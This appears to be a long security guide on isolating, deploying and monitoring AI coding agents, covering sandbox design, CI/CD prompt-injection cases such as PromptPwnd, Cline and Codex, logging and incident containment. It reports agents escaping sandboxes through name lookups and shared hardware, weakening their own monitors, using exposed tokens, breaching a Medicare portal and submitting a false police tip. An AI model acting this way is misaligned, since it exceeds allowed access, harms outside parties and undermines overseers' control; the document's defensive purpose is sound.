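Most companies' agents are far less likely to behave this way. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. But OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to match these capabilities soon. Attackers could use them deliberately, so a sandbox should be able to contain an agent that is trying to escape.

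### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the main changes up to 18 August:

- Stronger sandboxes enclose any job that runs code written by a model, as well as any software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output.
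- One break-in, whether into a job or into a supporting service, should not by itself open the internet or another internal network.
- OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced permanent access rights.
- OpenAI's own models will test the boundaries continuously with simulated attacks.

The second change is the most useful for other companies because they can check it on a network diagram. They can assume an attacker controls each component in turn and see what else that attacker could reach.

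These measures did not prevent the escape through name lookups in September. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that, in October, OpenAI stopped giving frontier models any internet access during training. *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes the replacement. The models practise on a stored and indexed copy of real web pages. Their programs run in a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine, so a program that escapes the container does not yet control the physical server. Firewalls and identity rules surround the servers.

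OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been separate. According to 虎嗅网, the environment still needed connections for measurements, logs and sign-in, and agents used one of these to get out. Agents in separate virtual machines also passed messages through shared hardware, though they had received hints in most of those tests. OpenAI says it fixed the problems and now monitors for such communication.

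A company with one bug-fixing agent hardly needs to worry about messages passed through shared hardware. The measurement service is a more practical concern, because almost every network has something like it, and people who design network zones tend to think about data and forget monitoring.

### A segmented layout for the bug-fixing agent

A layout for the bug-fixing agent can combine the recommendations from NVIDIA and the NSA, and the events at OpenAI help identify its weak points. The documentation and tracker servers are in separate zones, following the NSA's advice on data sensitivity. The company runs the tracker server itself because the NSA prefers local MCP servers for private data.

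| Zone | Contents |
|---|---|
| Harness | The agent loop, instruction files and memory; the model runs at its provider |
| Tool execution | A new virtual machine for each run, with a copy of the project's code |
| Public MCP server | The documentation server |
| Private MCP server | The tracker server |
| Broker | The tokens, and the rules that decide when to use them |
| Internal data | The code repositories and the issue tracker, including private issues |
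| Logs | Records from the other zones |

Two shared services complete the layout. An outgoing proxy handles all traffic to the internet, and a package mirror holds copies of approved libraries. The network allows these connections and refuses all others:

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Outgoing proxy | Calls to the model's provider, and to no other address |
| Harness | Tool execution | Starting commands and copying files in and out |
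| Harness | Documentation server and tracker server | Tool calls |
| Harness | Broker | Fetching the project's code and saving a new branch |
| Tracker server | Broker | Reading public issues and commenting on the one that started the run |
| Broker | Internal data | The same operations, with a token attached |
| Documentation server | Outgoing proxy | Reading one documentation site |
| Tool execution | Package mirror | Downloading approved libraries |
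| Harness, both MCP servers, broker, proxy and mirror | Logs | Adding records, but not reading or changing them |

Replies return over the connection that carried the request, and the receiving side cannot open a new one. The virtual machine cannot look up external hostnames. The harness copies the code in at the start of the run and collects the changed files at the end, so the virtual machine never contacts the repository.

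The package mirror does the same job as the service that failed at OpenAI, so it needs the most care. In this layout, it has no route to the internet. A separate process, which no agent can start, adds new libraries after someone approves them. Runs can download from the mirror but not upload to it. Even a read-only service may reveal traces of one run to another, so a company with several sensitive agents could give each run its own copy of the mirror.

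### What a compromised library could reach

Suppose one of the project's libraries contains malicious code, which runs when the agent starts the tests. In a flat network, every machine can contact every other, so the code could try to contact any of them. A typical careless setup would also keep the agent's tokens where the tests run.

| Target | Flat network | Segmented layout |
|---|---|---|
| The code in this run | Can read and change it | Can read and change the copy |
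| Other repositories and private issues | Can reach them with the agent's tokens | No connection |
| Tokens | Can copy any in the environment | None in this zone |
| The internet | Can contact any address | No connection |
| Other runs | Can contact their machines | No connection, but they share the mirror and perhaps the hardware |
| Logs | Can contact the log server and try to alter records | No connection |
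| The model's input | Can add text through the test output | Can add text through the test output |

The layout has nine components: seven zones and two shared services. In a flat network, each could open a connection to the other eight, giving 72 possible connections (9 × 8). The layout allows 15. The only one from the virtual machine goes to the package mirror. An attacker who also broke into the mirror could then reach the logs, but could only add records there. If the mirror had its own internet connection, as OpenAI's package service did, breaking into it would give the attacker access to the internet.

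The count doesn't reflect that some connections are more dangerous than others. It also shows that the layout helps least against an attacker who controls the harness. The harness can open connections to six of the other eight components, so such an attacker could do anything the broker's rules allow the agent to do. This is one reason to run tests and other untrusted code outside the harness.

The last row of the table is the same in both networks because the agent needs to read test results. A malicious library can print an instruction in those results. The model might then request a misleading comment or a bad code change, and the broker would carry out the request if its rules permitted it. Segmentation stops the library from acting directly, but not from influencing what the agent does.

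### What isolation costs

NVIDIA says the overhead of virtual machines is often modest compared with the time the model takes, but gives no figures. As a rough example, suppose an agent fixes a bug using 40 model calls of ten seconds each and 40 commands, and a virtual machine takes one second to start. Using one machine for the whole run adds one second to the 400 seconds of model calls. Starting a new one for every command adds 40 seconds, or 10%, which a developer would probably notice. One machine per run seems a reasonable compromise for this agent, since all the commands work on the same code.

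A sandbox should also reduce the number of approval requests. If the agent can read, write and run tests freely in the project folder, the user only has to review actions that cross the sandbox boundary. NVIDIA expects this to reduce approval fatigue, but again offers no measurements.

Isolation can also make agents less useful. McKerchar writes that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents too tightly. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new controls, and many of its research jobs were still on hold in mid-August. But OpenAI was rebuilding a large research network after a break-in, so its experience is probably a poor guide to the cost of a small layout that a company plans from the start.

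### Access that the task requires

A sandbox has to leave an agent the access it needs for its work. McKerchar gives the example of an agent that legitimately holds secrets and has internet access, and so can leak those secrets even if the sandbox has no flaws.

OpenAI describes a related case from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The testers had given the agents open internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol used it to try a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed and to register accounts with outside services. The institute named unclear instructions about internet use as a possible cause. Clearer instructions might have helped, but a short list of allowed destinations would have limited where the model could connect whether or not it followed instructions.

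The bug-fixing agent has less access than that, but it still has to deliver changed code. NVIDIA's guidance doesn't cover the risk of inaccurate or manipulated output, which it leaves to the user. If a planted instruction leads the agent to add a harmful line, the line passes through every boundary in the layout as part of an ordinary bug fix. The test build then runs it on other machines, which may hold credentials.

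## Agents in CI/CD pipelines

A test build can run a harmful line on machines that hold credentials because it is part of the CI/CD pipeline, which also publishes the finished program. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, whose pipeline service is called GitHub Actions, a change typically goes through these steps:

1. An event triggers the pipeline, such as a new issue or a pull request (a proposed code change).
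2. GitHub reads a workflow file in the repository, which lists the jobs to run, and starts a temporary machine for each job.
3. The jobs download the code and its libraries, build the program and test it. They may save files in a cache to speed up later runs.
4. A maintainer reviews the change and merges it into the main branch.
5. A release job builds the final version and publishes it to a registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript packages.

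Anyone with an account can trigger the first step of a public repository's pipeline, and the last step can put code on every customer's computer. Attackers were exploiting this connection before pipelines included agents. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 hostile issues, pull requests and comments sent to 61 public repositories, mostly within 43 minutes on 1 September. The commands hidden in them could run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into a script, and investigators found evidence of this in two cases. An agent makes such attacks easier because the hostile text can be ordinary language instead of a valid command.

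When an agent works inside a pipeline, the company has to limit what the agent can do with the pipeline's authority. If the pipeline builds the agent, the company instead has to protect the libraries, prompts, model version and MCP servers that make up the agent, since a change to any of them reaches all the agent's users.

### Attacks that reached or threatened a release

In July 2025, an attacker altered the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to a GitHub token with too much access in the extension's build configuration. The attacker used the token to add code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, reports that the code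 contained instructions for the assistant to delete data from customers' computers.

No control stopped the altered version from reaching customers, but a syntax error by the attacker prevented the code from running. AWS says no customer lost data. It revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. A narrower token would have kept the attacker out of the repository, and a mandatory review before release might have caught the change.

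In August 2025, malicious versions of packages from Nx, a software build tool, used AI tools on developers' machines to look for secrets. GitHub (2026) lists Nx among the projects where attackers targeted the pipeline. In both the Amazon Q and Nx cases, the attacker used an agent after compromising a release.

Attackers can also get into a pipeline through its agent. In December 2025, the security firm Aikido published a pattern it calls PromptPwnd, in which a workflow puts an outsider's text into the prompt of an agent that has powerful tokens and tools. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* shows this with the workflow that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The agent in the workflow had access to a model key, a cloud token and a GitHub token, and could edit public issues. In a private copy with test credentials, a planted instruction got the agent to write secrets into an issue. Google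 fixed the workflow within four days. Aikido, which sells scanners for such flaws, also found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies but did not name them.

The February 2026 release incident involving Cline, a coding agent, reached users. Cline's *Post-mortem* describes a workflow added on 21 December 2025 in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and the agent could run shell commands. The workflow could only read the code and write to issues, but it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow. An attacker who controlled the issue workflow could plant files in the cache that the release workflow would run with access to the publishing keys.

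Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline did not act on the report until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. While replacing its keys, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which installed the agent OpenClaw without the user's permission. The version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* estimates that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times.

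OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the harm was small, but an attacker could have used the same token to publish malware. Cline has removed the workflow, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials and replaced its permanent npm tokens. It now tests that revoked credentials no longer work, because npm's management page had shown no active tokens while the exposed one still worked.

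The most significant later case involves OpenAI's Codex, whose npm package has millions of downloads a month. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) starts from a workflow that anyone could trigger, in which Codex chose labels for new issues. *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the researchers escaped the agent's sandbox in their own test environment and took two pipeline tokens from the memory of another process on the same machine. They then worked out how the tokens could be used to reach the release job.

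Worty and Madder say they gained control of the publishing pipeline, but the evidence Antipov describes does not fully support that claim. They did not publish a malicious version, and they escaped the sandbox under a looser setting than OpenAI's workflow used. GitHub had also restricted the cache in June, which may have blocked part of their attack. Still, the test shows that hiding a token from the agent's environment is not enough if the token remains elsewhere on the machine. OpenAI replaced the agent with a plain model call, which can choose labels but cannot run commands.

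### How common vulnerable workflows are

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub referred to Anthropic's component for running Claude Code by September 2026. The best count of vulnerable workflows comes from Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They traced whether text that outsiders can write reached a prompt and then a tool or script in 13,392 workflows that use AI. After reviewing the results by hand, they judged 496 workflows (3.7%) exploitable, of which 343 were previously unknown. The exploitable workflows included the Codex labelling workflow.

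In 419 of the 496 cases, the risk came from a later script that used the model's answer, for example by applying whatever labels the model returned. Such a script would still act on the answer if the model had no tools, so the fix is to check the answer against a fixed list of labels. Many of the cases would probably do limited harm, such as adding a wrong label or comment. Wang and colleagues judged the workflows by reading them, so the count doesn't measure how many have been exploited.

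Restricting who can start the agent is a simple protection, but only 21 of the 1,033 AI components that Wang and colleagues examined had a setting for this. The components for Claude Code and Codex require write access to the repository by default, although owners can switch this off, as Cline did. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* describes a subtler weakness where owners had allowed automated accounts to start the agent. The checks relied on account names, so an outsider's app could pass as a trusted one. OpenAI has since tightened its check, and Anthropic has clarified its documentation.

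Wang and colleagues also suggest giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text through a restricted command. This keeps text written by a stranger out of the maintainer's instructions, but the agent still reads it. Daelman reports that attacks on Claude Code worked even when the agent fetched the text itself, so the job's permissions matter more than how the agent gets the text.

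### Limiting jobs that outsiders can trigger

A job that handles a stranger's text or code should have read-only access and no secrets. GitHub has changed some defaults to make this easier. One type of trigger runs a workflow with the repository's token and secrets even when the pull request comes from an outsider. If the workflow then downloads and runs the proposed code, the outsider gains that access. Since June, the standard download component has blocked common forms of this, according to GitHub (2026). GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes another change, which prevents any run that an outsider can trigger from writing to the main branch's cache. Cline's triage job depended on that kind of write access.

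Isbarov and colleagues tested several safeguards by running real workflows in temporary repositories. They used nine attacks that arrive through a pull request and five harmless review tasks:

| Safeguard | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not store the GitHub token with the downloaded code | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
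| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, from the download | 3 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| The token, tool and file measures together | 2 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| The token, tool, file and author measures together | 0 | 3 |

The token measure takes one line in a workflow file and had no downside in these tests, so every project should use it. The author filter stopped all nine attacks, but only because they all came from outsiders, whom it blocks from using the agent. An agent that fixes publicly reported bugs can't use this filter because it has to accept reports from outsiders.

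Attacks on the agent's judgment were the hardest to stop. In one test, a pull request contained a security flaw and an instruction file that told the reviewer to leave such code alone. Claude reported the flaw only when the file was absent. No tool rule can block this attack, since the harm comes from what the agent fails to mention. The row for agents that may only advise shows nine successful attacks for a similar reason. Such an agent can't merge a bad change, but its misleading review may persuade a person to do so.

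Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack in the pull request's text but neither instruction-file attack. Two instruction-file attacks on Claude Code also worked on GitLab in all five runs, so the problem isn't specific to GitHub. With samples this small, an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

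### Separating proposals from changes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in pipelines, is based on a design in which the agent can only propose changes and a separate job applies them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the system's designers assume the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. GitInject did not test this kind of design.

The agent works in a container with read-only access to the repository and no secrets. Other containers hold the model key and the MCP credentials, and a firewall limits the agent's connections. When the agent requests a comment or code change, the system stores the request until the agent has finished. Ordinary code then checks the type of each request, limits the number of requests, and removes secrets and unwanted content. A separate job with narrow write permissions applies what remains.

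GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes an AI-based check that looks for injections, leaked secrets and malicious code before that job runs. This check is another filter, so the system does not rely on it alone. Owners can weaken the design by adding their own steps, which GitHub says need a separate security review. GitHub's description gives no attack success rates, so the case for the design depends on how it divides authority. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which defines that division in detail, was still a working draft in October.

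GitLab's pipeline agents run in a virtual machine with a sandbox and configurable limits on outgoing connections. Each run uses a composite identity that combines a service account with the person who started it. GitLab does not require human approval during these runs. It scans for prompt injection, but by default its public service records suspected attacks without blocking them.

The tools these agents have determine whether they avoid the lethal trifecta, as GitLab claims they do. In one of GitLab's own examples, an agent reads a pipeline token and posts it in a public review comment. Blocking outside connections doesn't prevent this because the comment goes through GitLab itself, although a scanner that removes secrets may catch the token.

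### One bug report from trigger to release

Suppose the company moves its bug-fixing agent to a design like GitHub's, and a stranger files issue 820:

1. The workflow checks who triggered it. The company wants reports from strangers, so a maintainer glances at each new issue and adds a label that starts the agent.
2. The agent reads the issue and the code in its container. It writes a fix and proposes one pull request and one comment.
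3. After the agent stops, the AI-based check examines both proposals, and the fixed rules confirm that their type and number are allowed.
4. A separate job creates the pull request and posts the comment.
5. The pipeline tests the change in a job without secrets or write access to the release cache.
6. A maintainer who did not rely on the agent's summary reads the change and merges it.
7. A release job starts from the main branch, builds the program again and publishes it.

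Step 5 needs particular care because the agent's branch is in the company's own repository, so restrictions on code from forks may not apply to it. The company should still treat the code as untrusted, because an outsider's report helped shape it.

If issue 820 contains a planted instruction, the design's protection depends on what the instruction asks for:

| Request in the planted instruction | What stands in the way |
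|---|---|
| Reveal a key | The agent's container has none |
| Publish a new version | Only the release job can publish |
| Flood the tracker with comments | The limit of one comment |
| Post a link to a malicious site | A rule that removes web addresses |
| Add a harmful line to the fix | The AI-based check, the tests and the maintainer |

The harmful line is the hardest to stop because the agent's job is to change code. A second AI reviewer may help, but it must not load instruction files from the change it is reviewing. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and neither GitInject nor Wang and colleagues measured how often maintainers catch harmful code written by an agent. Reviewers have a better chance of catching it when changes are small.

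### Building and releasing the agent itself

The company may also distribute its bug-fixing agent to customers, who then depend on the pipeline that builds it. As the Cline case showed, a permanent publishing token is a poor way to protect that pipeline. With a short-lived publishing identity, the pipeline service confirms which repository and workflow a job belongs to. The registry checks this against the publisher the owner registered and grants permission for that release, so there is no token to steal between releases.

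An attacker who controls the release job can still use its identity, so the job needs its own machine, no cache from other jobs and a trigger that only maintainers can use. The registry can also have flaws, and *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports one in npm's version of this system.

A signed build adds a record, called provenance, that links the package to its source code and the workflow that built it. Cline now publishes this record with every version, which would expose a package uploaded from elsewhere with a stolen token, but not malicious code that went through the proper workflow. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a malicious npm release with valid provenance. Customers should check the record but not treat it as proof that the code is safe.

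The company also has to pin its dependencies to reviewed versions, and the software that installs them must confirm that it received those versions. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, did not check that a plugin's files matched its pin.

A bill of materials lists what went into a release. For ordinary software, this mainly means code and libraries, but an agent's behaviour depends on more than that. The company's list would need:

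- the exact versions and fingerprints of the harness, its libraries and its plugins;
- the model's name, version and settings;
- fingerprints of the system prompt and instruction files;
- each tool's description and schema, and the version or address of each MCP server;
- the tool policy, network allowlist and credential scopes.

If someone discovers a malicious MCP server, the company can find every release that used it. A hosted model or remote server can change without a new release, so for these the list records only what the company tested.

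Regression tests rerun earlier attacks to check that a new version has not reopened an old weakness. The company should run them after any change to the list, including a new sentence in the system prompt or a new model. Isbarov and colleagues have released GitInject for this kind of testing. It uses real pipelines because simulations can miss the details that decide whether an attack works. Of the 69 attack routes they tried, 14 worked. AgentDojo, adapted for the comparison, missed ten of those, and two other simulated benchmarks missed all 14. One reason was that the simulations did not reproduce where the pipeline stored its token.

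The company should run each test many times. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, five independent runs have about a 77% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The release should also fail the test if a forbidden tool call gets past the gateway.

When a bad version gets through, the company needs to return to an earlier one quickly. The fault may be in the prompt, the model or a tool rather than the program, so the company should restore everything on the bill of materials together. If the old version of a hosted model is no longer available, the company has to test a replacement or switch the agent off.

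Withdrawing a release doesn't remove the copies already on customers' machines. AWS removed Amazon Q 1.84.0 from distribution but still had to tell customers to replace existing installations. A rollback doesn't recover stolen keys or remove false notes from an agent's memory either, so the company also has to work out when the bad version first ran.

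## Logging, detection and stopping an agent

To find out when a bad version first ran and what it did, a company needs records of earlier runs. Ordinary application logs are a poor source. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney of the monitoring company Datadog report that a log of one of the company's own agents could show the agent's last call to a service without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it.

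### What a usable record contains

Suppose the bug-fixing agent handles issue 815, the report with a planted instruction to quote a related private issue. A usable record of the run would include these entries:

| Entry | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| The input and its sources | System prompt, version 14; the text of issue 815, from an outside user; two notes from memory | Who could have influenced the agent? |
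| Each tool call with its arguments | Open private issue 790 | What exactly did the agent request? |
| The identities involved | A maintainer started the run, the bug-fixing agent made the request, and the broker used its tracker token | Who acted, and with whose authority? |
| The policy decision | Allowed by rule 1, policy version 6 | Did a control fail, or did the rules permit this? |
| The result | The text of issue 790 | What data did the agent receive? |
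| Every memory write | A note about the fix, with a list of its sources | What could affect later runs? |

The record needs separate fields for the identities of the engineer and the agent, because their actions look the same in a service's own log when the agent uses the engineer's token. The record should also include refused calls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend prioritizing incidents where a guardrail triggered or a person denied an action.

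Each run's log should also link to the bill of materials for the version that ran. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that relays requests between applications and model providers. Levine and colleagues point out that a list of models alone would not have shown which applications used those versions.

The harness cannot record everything. Datadog's researchers reproduced an attack in which a malicious skill sent out a GitHub token while the coding agent was still preparing the skill's text for the model. The model then refused to run the skill. A log of the model's input and output would have shown a successful refusal, even though the token had already been sent. The sandbox, broker and outgoing proxy therefore need their own logs. MCP leaves logging to developers, so a company has to check what each server records.

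A central gateway can miss whole agents. Datadog found applications in its own environment that contacted model providers without going through the approved gateway.

### A harmful run made of normal steps

Suppose the company has left out rule 5, which bars the agent from posting publicly after it requests a private issue. The run on issue 815 might then look like this:

| Step | Why it looks normal |
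|---|---|
| The agent reads issue 815 | Every run starts with a report |
| It searches for similar issues | Most runs do this |
| It opens private issue 790 | Rule 1 permits it, and some crashes match private reports |
| It edits a file on a new branch and starts a test build | This is its job |
| It comments on issue 815 | Rule 2 permits it, and most runs end with a comment |

The comment contains text from issue 790. A detector has to compare the argument of the last call with the result of the third step to detect this. A search for copied text would find a direct quotation but could miss a paraphrase.

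The company could instead raise an alert whenever a run opens a private issue and later comments in public. This would catch the paraphrase too, but it would also flag every legitimate run that does both. Using rule 5 as an alarm instead of a prohibition lets the agent do more work, but the comment is already public when someone reads the alert.

Datadog uses a similar method. One of its detectors looks for a prompt that seems to request stolen data, followed by sensitive tool output in the same session. Datadog limited the detector to credentials and certain kinds of personal data because agents handle ordinary email addresses all the time. A match does not prove that data left the company, so investigators also need a record of an answer, network request or later action that exposed it.

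### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own logs can destroy evidence while following what looks like a routine request. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent has broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems used to monitor them.

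The agencies recommend isolating agents so they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. The segmented layout already prevents the harness from reading or changing records, but an attacker who controlled the harness could still omit a call from its reports or invent one. The broker and the proxy therefore keep separate records, and software compares them with the harness's. If the broker handled three tracker requests but the harness reported only two, someone should investigate.

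Even an accurate log can mislead investigators. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log shows a trusted agent doing the kind of work it normally does, which delays detection.

### Volume and privacy

A complete record can be very large because the harness resends most of the same text to the model at every turn. Suppose the input grows by 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) per turn over 40 turns. Saving the full input each time would store 1.64 million tokens, only 80,000 of them new. The company can instead save each passage once and record which passages went into each turn and which ones the harness shortened or dropped.

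System prompts are an easy place to start. They made up 69% of input tokens in the traces Datadog analysed for a 2026 report, and the same prompt often recurs in thousands of runs. Datadog's median customer averaged more than twice as many tokens per request as a year earlier.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with a full record. The bug-fixing agent's log would contain private issues, users' names and perhaps a token that a program printed. Anyone who broke into the log server could read all of it. The company should mask credentials before storing anything and keep the full text in a restricted store, where it can expire sooner than the list of actions.

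However, early deletion can destroy evidence that investigators need, since they often learn what to look for only much later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes unauthorised access from January that the company did not discover until August. A company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days could not have found it. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records longest for agents that can reach sensitive systems.

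### Behavioural baselines

A baseline describes an agent's usual behaviour, such as which tools it calls, in what order and how often. For the bug-fixing agent, it might show that most runs use 30 to 60 commands and post one comment. A run with 400 commands would then raise an alert.

Baselines built on human behavior do not suit agents. A coding agent may start many programs at once, which an older detection system can mistake for an attack. According to Help Net Security, the AWS and SANS guide advises companies to collect at least 30 days of data before tuning their detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents. The detector is least reliable during this period, while those agents are already running.

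Thirty days may also be too short to capture rare but legitimate behaviour. If the bug-fixing agent runs 20 times a day, the company collects 600 runs. Something that happens in one run out of 1,000 has about a 55% chance of not appearing in that data, and could cause a false alarm later. A longer period would help, but a new model or system prompt can change the agent's behaviour and make the old data misleading. An attack already under way when collection starts becomes part of the baseline.

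The company can use fixed rules without first collecting a month of data. For example, the bug-fixing agent has no reason to contact an unlisted address, so the company can treat the first attempt as suspicious.

Levine and colleagues treat unusual behaviour as a reason to investigate rather than as evidence of an attack. They would not raise a security alert just because an agent used more tokens than usual. They used a monitoring product that Datadog sells and report no rates of false alarms or missed attacks, so their account is more useful for deciding what to collect than for judging how well detection works.

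### Searching whole trajectories

A trajectory-level detector evaluates a whole run instead of a single event. Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how difficult this is at scale. The company first used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

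That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they included the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%). Claude reviewed those, found the same four incidents and identified no others as serious.

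These figures do not give a false-alarm rate, because the first scan looked for internet access rather than wrongdoing. They do not give a miss rate either, and finding four incidents Anthropic already knew about is only a weak test of whether the search would find unknown ones. A better test would mix in harmful runs that the searchers had not seen and count how many the search finds.

The second stage could not have been done by hand, because at one minute per transcript, a full-time reader would need about 77 years to read 9.2 million transcripts. But a model that reads transcripts also reads any instructions planted in them. Levine and colleagues note that these instructions could sway the model's verdict, though a reviewing model without tools cannot take any other action.

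False alarms matter even when a detector is fairly accurate. Suppose a company has 50,000 runs, ten of them harmful, and its detector catches 90% of harmful runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch nine harmful runs, miss one and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about one alert in 57 would be real.

A detector also has to cover the right runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". OpenAI's staff did not know about the message board the agents were using. The company has since expanded its monitoring.

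### Detection delays in public cases

In several cases from 2026, the developer found an agent's action weeks or months later by searching old transcripts:

| Case | Date of the act | Developer discovered it | Notice to those affected | Time from act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to an outside system by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September | At least six months |
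| OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |

The police tip is one of the cases behind Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The report describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the four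 incidents from its earlier search.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a form claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms in general. Browser agents routinely submit forms, so detection based on a baseline of normal behavior might not have flagged this one.

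The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In a statement reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), they confirmed that they heard from Anthropic on 7 October.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline of the Australian case from documents tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI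 found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. That delay accounts for 29 of the 83 days. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the disclosure.

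Better detectors would shorten only part of such a delay. A company also needs a deadline for telling those affected, and a contact who will read the message promptly. The company running the bug-fixing agent, for example, could decide in advance who will tell the people named in a private issue if it leaks.

### Containing a running agent

If the company notices a problem while the agent is still running, it can limit the damage. According to Help Net Security, the AWS and SANS guide calls for action on four layers at once. For the bug-fixing agent, they would work like this:

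| Layer | Action | What could continue without the other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and sessions | Revoke the agent's tokens and end its sessions | Code already running in the virtual machine |
| Outgoing connections | Make the proxy refuse every address | Comments on the public tracker, which go through the broker |
| Tools and state | Refuse all tool calls and freeze the virtual machine and memory | Use of a stolen token from another computer |
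| Data and logging | Close private issues to the agent and record more detail | Changes to the code |

At first, freezing the agent's virtual machine and memory is better than deleting them, because they may hold the only evidence of what happened. The company also has to cancel builds the agent has already started, discard any comments or changes waiting for approval, and revoke access the agent passed to other agents. If the company stopped only the model, a program the agent launched earlier could keep running.

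A circuit breaker takes such steps automatically when a run crosses a set threshold. According to the guide, the reason is that an agent will not stop to reconsider after a warning, as a person might. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a working example, in which a classifier checks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

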